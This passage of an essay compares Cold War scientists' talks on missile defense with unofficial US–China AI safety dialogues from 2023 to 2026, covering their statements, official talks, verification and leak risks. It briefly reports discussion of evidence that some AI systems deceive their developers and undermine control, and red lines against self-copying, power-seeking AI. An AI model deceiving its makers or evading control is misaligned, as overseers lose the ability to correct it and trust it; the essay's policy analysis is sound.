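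The same reader asked whether Martin thought the talks were necessary for the treaty or had merely helped. Martin answered that they were probably not necessary, but that if they had any effect, it was to lead Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits and be enthusiastic about them. Martin admitted to having spent little time on the details of SALT, and those details weaken the answer. The Americans were the first to offer to limit each side to defending its capital, in April 1970, and the Soviet side only had to accept.

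### Papers that could settle it

The most useful documents would be the commission's papers from the winter of 1969–70, which should show what its members read about missile defense and stability, and who wrote it. A summary of American statements at Helsinki would be evidence for the officials' influence. A memorandum from the Academy that used the Study Group's arguments would be the best evidence yet for the scientists' influence, especially if Ustinov or Brezhnev had written comments on it.

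The minutes of the technical review that winter would show who represented the Academy and what they said. If the participants discussed only decoys, radars and massed attacks, technical problems could explain the decision with little influence from the scientists. If someone argued that even a good defense would lead the Americans to add warheads, historians would want to know where that person had learned the argument. The Soviet delegation's instructions before and after the first round would show whether either discussion changed the country's position.

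The best-known collection of Soviet papers on these weapons begins shortly after the treaty. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the party secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990, kept copies of official documents and his own notes, which are now at the Hoover Institution in California. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses them to reconstruct Soviet decisions of the 1980s in detail. No comparable collection is known for the years before the treaty.

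## Unofficial AI dialogues between Western and Chinese researchers, 2023–2026

Several people who organize or support unofficial talks on artificial intelligence (AI) between Western and Chinese experts cite the Cold War as a precedent, although historians cannot say how much the scientists' talks of the 1960s achieved. In September 2026 Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reported that Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, had counted 12 such dialogues. Many deal with AI safety, by which Western participants usually mean preventing AI systems from causing a disaster through accident, misuse or loss of human control.

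### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

In July 2019, Tsinghua University hosted a forum in Beijing where experts from several countries discussed AI. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, then approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, about a dialogue between the United States and China, and the first round took place that October. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, gave this account at a webinar transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

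Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, said the organizers had feared an arms race in which each country built up its AI because the other was doing so. In nuclear nonproliferation, he said, useful norms had first emerged between the two superpowers and then spread to other countries. The organizers hoped AI norms would develop the same way.

Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's policy chief under President Joe Biden, later led the American delegation. The two teams had met 11 times by January 2025, in third countries or online. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li counts 12 rounds and notes that the Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, both private, paid for them.

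The main product is a glossary. Early on, the participants found that they had no shared definitions of important AI terms, so they wrote parallel American and Chinese ones. They published the glossary in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that everyone agreed on the need to manage AI risks but not on what the risks were. Some were familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse.

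The talks may also have had some effect on nuclear policy. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said proudly that the two teams had already found they agreed on this. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the talks, claimed more, telling the webinar that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary." Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* instead credits the official talks of May 2024. Nobody has described how the idea got from the experts to either president. The United States had already adopted the principle in 2022, so the experts' influence, if any, was probably on the Chinese side or on the decision to make a joint statement.

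### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is the series that most resembles Pugwash. Eminent scientists meet for a few days and sign a public statement. The founders are Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum organizes the series.

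| Session | Date | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Registration and outside audits of advanced models, and immediate shutdown of unsafe ones |
| Beijing | March 2024 | "Red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | An international body, safety guarantees from developers, and money for research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Testing and monitoring of advanced models, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
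| London | April 2026 | Joint efforts to stop terrorists, criminals and individuals from using AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks |

The first session met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before a British government summit on AI. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from Russell's research center, CHAI, lists informing official processes as one of the session's aims. The participants demanded audits and shutdowns in the statement they issued there (IDAIS, 2023).

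In Beijing they proposed red lines prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signers included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the officials expressed enthusiasm, but does not name them or describe anything they did afterward.

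According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the Venice session was about how to enforce those red lines. The participants suggested setting warning levels short of each line. A model below the warning level would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to give the authorities a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the system is very unlikely to cause harm. The participants also wanted funding for independent research on safety and verification to grow until it equaled a third of spending on AI research and development.

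Participants at the Shanghai session discussed evidence that some AI systems already deceive their developers and undermine attempts to control them. The signers included a researcher at the American company Anthropic and two officials of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which has direct government ties. The scientists again met senior Chinese officials and company executives.

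At the Royal Society in London, the participants turned to a more immediate danger. They judged that within a year people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed, and that similar biological risks would follow more slowly. In the full text, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they ask for mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA and for legally binding thresholds at which developers would have to test a model before release and, where necessary, delay it. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists London as the fifth session and names no later one.

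### Tsinghua and the Europeans

The Tsinghua center also held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025, in partnership with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a conflict-mediation organization in Geneva. Their joint summary, *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026), says the participants came from think tanks, international organizations, technology companies and universities, but does not name them.

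The experts worked through two imagined crises. In one, a military decision-support system at sea mistakes a civilian ship for a threat, and the countries involved have no agreed way to communicate about it. In the other, AI-enabled weapons cause unintended harm in a land conflict, and the experts had to decide how to divide responsibility among the algorithm, its operators and the people overseeing them. They recommended slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical moments so that people have time to judge.

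Participants consistently agreed only that the risks are urgent and that the talks should continue. The organizers reported no effect on any government's policy. They recommended inviting defense and foreign policy officials as observers so that future discussions would be more useful to governments.

Other meetings have had narrower subjects. In December 2025, for example, American and Chinese experts met in Vienna to discuss how AI could help operators run nuclear power plants more safely, according to GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026).

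### The official talks

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on AI chips. Ryan Hass, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings talks, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. The Brookings talks had been going on for more than four years by then, but the two governments still arrived with different agendas.

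No further official talks on AI took place for two years, but the unofficial talks continued throughout. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's main order on AI safety within hours. That September Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

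Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry announced afterward that he and Xi had agreed to set up an official AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, and that talks could begin in four to eight weeks. They seem to have started later than that, since Xiao (2026) wrote on 3 September in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

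Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides had agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) also reported the plan. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #82*, Xi then spent three days at the White House, where AI was discussed again.

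Of these steps, the incident channel is closest to what the unofficial participants had asked for. Xiao had proposed communication about AI incidents in May, and on 3 September she suggested that each government designate an emergency contact. But rival governments have set up hotlines for decades, and officials could easily have thought of one for AI themselves. A hotline may also go unused. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a line set up for crises, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

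### Who makes the comparison

The strongest claim comes from Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice session. His *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published soon after the session, called Pugwash influential in achieving several treaties, including the ABM Treaty, but offered no evidence. He concluded that only disinterested scientists who know AI from the inside have a chance of restraining the companies and governments rushing to develop it. Not all the scientists are disinterested, however, since the signers in Venice included Zhipu AI's chief scientist and a member of Anthropic's technical staff.

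The participants in the Beijing session made a more cautious comparison, writing that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe," as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. This comparison credits governments as well as scientists and does not mention a particular treaty.

A researcher who supervised Rani Martin's study of Pugwash saw "clear parallels" between the ABM Treaty and military AI, and concluded that unofficial talks would be worth funding in some cases. In 2023, Fynn Heide, who now heads the Safe AI Forum, helped write *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organizers of AI dialogues that drew partly on research about comparable past events (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023).

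David Edelman, another member of the Brookings group, compares the AI talks with the Cold War mainly to argue that rivals can discuss their security without trusting each other. He thinks unofficial participants can offer governments better ideas but can never claim better access than diplomats have.

Kimmel thinks China is trying to match the American nuclear arsenal before it accepts limits, and may do the same with AI. In 1967, Andrei Gromyko raised a similar objection to American talk of "stability".

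### Access to leaders

Chinese participants appear to have at least as much access to their leaders as the Soviet academicians had. Fu Ying signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, and the Tsinghua center does commissioned research for the foreign ministry. Western scientists have also spoken directly to senior Chinese officials, whereas the Americans in the 1960s depended mostly on Soviet colleagues to pass on their argument.

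At least one Chinese expert with access to the country's top leaders shares the Western scientists' concern about loss of control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned about AI systems that improve themselves at a conference in Shanghai that July. It is unknown whether he raised this danger in the briefing, or whether meetings with Westerners influenced his views.

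Closeness to the state also makes Chinese researchers' views harder to interpret. Li writes that Western researchers often cannot tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or an official one. Westerners had the same difficulty with Soviet delegates, who traveled with written directives. This is less of a drawback if the purpose is to reach the government, as Victor Weisskopf argued about Pugwash.

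The American side seems to have less influence in Washington than it did in the 1960s. Jerome Wiesner and his colleagues argued against missile defense to the Soviets and, in person, to President Johnson. Kahl, Hass and Edelman have all served in government, but Li finds that the experts in the AI dialogues and the people who brief Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate circles. Those who brief Congress mostly want to keep the American lead. A Chinese expert who carried a message home from these talks therefore could not assume that Washington agreed with it.

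### What the participants have to pass on

At the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, the Americans argued against missile defense and proposed a treaty, and most of their Soviet listeners disagreed. The scientists who sign the IDAIS statements mostly agree already, so their sessions offer less chance to change anyone's mind.

The dialogues' message has also changed from one session to the next, moving from red lines to institutions, then to deception, then to cyberattacks and biology. The London statement alone lists twelve priorities. A participant briefing a minister would have to choose among them, and two participants might well choose differently.

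The best candidate for a single, settled argument concerns misuse. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article by a participant in unofficial talks, sets it out. If the United States restricts access to an AI model that can hack hospitals and power grids, but a Chinese company releases an equally capable one, terrorists and criminals will use the Chinese model. The same would happen if China restricted its models and the United States did not. Neither country can protect itself alone, so both have a reason to adopt similar controls.

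Like the case against missile defense, this argument requires each government to consider what the other will do, and it leads to a definite policy. It depends on the two countries' models being similar in ability. Several estimates in 2026 put the best Chinese models about six to twelve months behind the best American ones, which would give the United States some time to repair its systems before criminals had a Chinese equivalent. The argument is also easier to accept than the one about missile defense, because it does not depend on the idea that protecting people can endanger them.

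### Leaders' own reasons to agree

American and Chinese leaders already have reasons to cooperate that did not come from the dialogues. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. The Geopolitechs author took part in the unofficial talks but thinks Mythos was probably what put AI safety back on the official agenda, and compares it with the accidents and crises that led to earlier agreements.

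The London session ended on 19 April 2026. Five days later an American Treasury official told reporters that Trump and Xi would discuss AI safety and the threat from non-state actors, which was also the subject of the London statement. It would be hard to credit the scientists for the choice of topic, because they and the Treasury were probably both reacting to the same new models.

Chinese leaders have also expressed concern about AI. In July 2026, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control," according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo collects statements that support cooperation, so it isn't evidence of how typical they are of Chinese policy.

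These shared worries make an AI agreement more likely than Soviet-American relations in 1964 made one on missile defense. They also mean the dialogues can contribute less. If the two governments reach an agreement out of fear of hackers, historians will find it as hard to isolate the scientists' influence as they do with the ABM Treaty.

Both governments also have strong reasons to refuse. Each wants to lead in AI, and ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each sees the other as the problem. Xiao points out that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and that Beijing has not said publicly what it wants from the official dialogue.

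### Checking compliance from outside

Satellites could photograph the radars and launchers that the ABM Treaty limited, but a dangerous AI model is a file that its developer can store in any data center. To judge it thoroughly, an inspector would need its training data, its code and its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Promises would be hard to enforce without this access, but the Geopolitechs article explains that some Chinese experts fear foreign inspectors would use it to spy on Chinese companies.

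The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of such promises. *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the Washington think tank R Street, notes that the Soviet Union began a huge secret weapons program immediately after signing the convention, and the countries that kept their word could not detect the violation. The paper concludes that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. This argument applies best to limits on what a country develops in secret. It is weaker against an agreement to share warnings, because a government that receives a false or late warning is hardly worse off than one that receives none.

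Some checks are possible today because leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, which lets foreigners test those models directly. An American government center has evaluated DeepSeek's V4 model and judged it about eight months behind the best American ones. Such tests cannot reveal what a company has kept private, and the most capable American models are available only through their makers.

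The Venice participants wanted governments to fund better verification methods, including independent audits, tamper-resistant records and features built into AI chips that could help confirm how their owners use them. They hoped these would eventually let one country check another's claims without learning its secrets. Verification is where AI compares least favorably with missile defense, because much of the technology is still a research proposal, while the satellites needed to verify a missile treaty were already flying in the 1960s.

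### Knowledge inside companies

The Soviet and American governments owned their missile programs and could order them stopped. Edelman notes that AI is largely a private invention and that no government has a monopoly on it. Xiao calls the result an "expertise-authority gap." Companies, universities and specialist groups understand the newest systems best, but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis.

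This makes agreement harder, partly because a government may not know enough about its own companies' models to make a credible promise about them. Officials also need the companies' advice, and Singer recommends that American negotiators work closely with the companies while remembering that they have their own interests. The China–Europe group also worried that corporate control of AI weakens states' ability to govern it.

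Private ownership gives the AI dialogues one advantage over the talks of the 1960s, because a company's head of research can change how it tests its models after a meeting. No Soviet academician had that kind of authority over the design of Moscow's missile defense system. People from ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer StepFun have signed IDAIS statements. Their signatures do not bind their companies, and the organizers have not published evidence that any developer changed its practices as a result.

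### Different meanings of safety

According to Geopolitechs, Chinese participants in the talks mostly discuss existing problems, such as American chip restrictions, content rules, and copyright in training data. The Americans worry more about catastrophes and about future systems that deceive people or escape control. Some Chinese experts ask why the United States should lead a discussion of safety when it has no general federal law on AI. The Americans reply that state laws and older federal rules already apply, and that acting after a disaster would be too late.

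Official language can hide the difference. Kimmel warns that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may partly mean protection from foreign technology and threats. An agreement that the two sides interpret differently would be worth little. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking with the intent of gaining commercial advantage. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and Kimmel considers the promise a failure.

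The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary lets each side see what the other means by a word, but it cannot make them worry about the same things. There is some evidence that their concerns are converging anyway. Singer writes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks and that its results, according to an Anthropic co-founder, were similar to Anthropic's.

### Chips and suspicion

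Many Americans suspect that China will offer cooperation on safety in return for better access to American chips. The Chinese delegation's conduct in Geneva supports this suspicion. Singer would reject such an exchange and wants the talks confined to extreme risks that neither country can manage alone. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic negotiations.

Some Chinese, in turn, suspect that the United States proposes rules when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by Concordia AI, favors exchanging information on incidents and testing methods, but writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington designed alone.

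The history of missile defense gives some support to discussing chip controls alongside AI safety, since SALT became possible only after Washington agreed to discuss offensive missiles as well as defenses. But the comparison is limited because the United States was then asked to restrain its own missiles in return for equal Soviet restraint. Easing chip controls would instead give China more of the computing power that makes dangerous models possible.

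### Leaks

In *Topics for track IIs*, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams (2024) examine two ways unofficial talks could do harm. Participants might explain how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal how advanced their country's systems already are. The first can happen even in talks about safety. Guest and Williams give the example of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, which makes the model easier to control and therefore more useful, including to a military rival.

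They suggest less risky topics, such as company safety procedures, national regulation, red lines and ways to detect when a system is behaving abnormally. Singer would also let the two sides compare how they organize attempts to make a model misbehave, while keeping the methods secret.

If a country reveals its progress, a rival could use the information to find weaknesses, or race harder on learning that it is close behind. But governments sometimes race because they overestimate each other, and better information could calm them. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, and another in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a country's chance of winning.

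Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have argued for safety talks on the grounds that they give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Beijing presumably hopes to learn as much about the United States, and a Chinese security official who reads such remarks has a reason to restrict who attends.

### When diplomats take over

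By the last stage of SALT, official talks had made unofficial ones largely unnecessary. The AI negotiations are far from that stage, and both governments are still recruiting people who understand the subject. An article on China-US Focus argues that unofficial talks can become more useful once official ones exist, by widening the agenda and bringing in scientists and companies.

Edelman argues for keeping the unofficial dialogues because officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, and because they can disown any idea that outsiders have tried out for them. Xiao adds that direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become harder, and that some worry taking part could harm their careers or their ability to travel. Official talks will not solve that problem unless the governments also protect the researchers' meetings.

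Kimmel's survey suggests that the unofficial participants could learn from diplomats. He asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial AI talks to rate twelve possible topics for the two governments. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The survey is weak evidence about either profession as a whole, because it had only 13 respondents, whom Kimmel found mainly through personal contacts. Still, it gives the scientists a reason to show their proposals to experienced China negotiators before presenting them to a minister.
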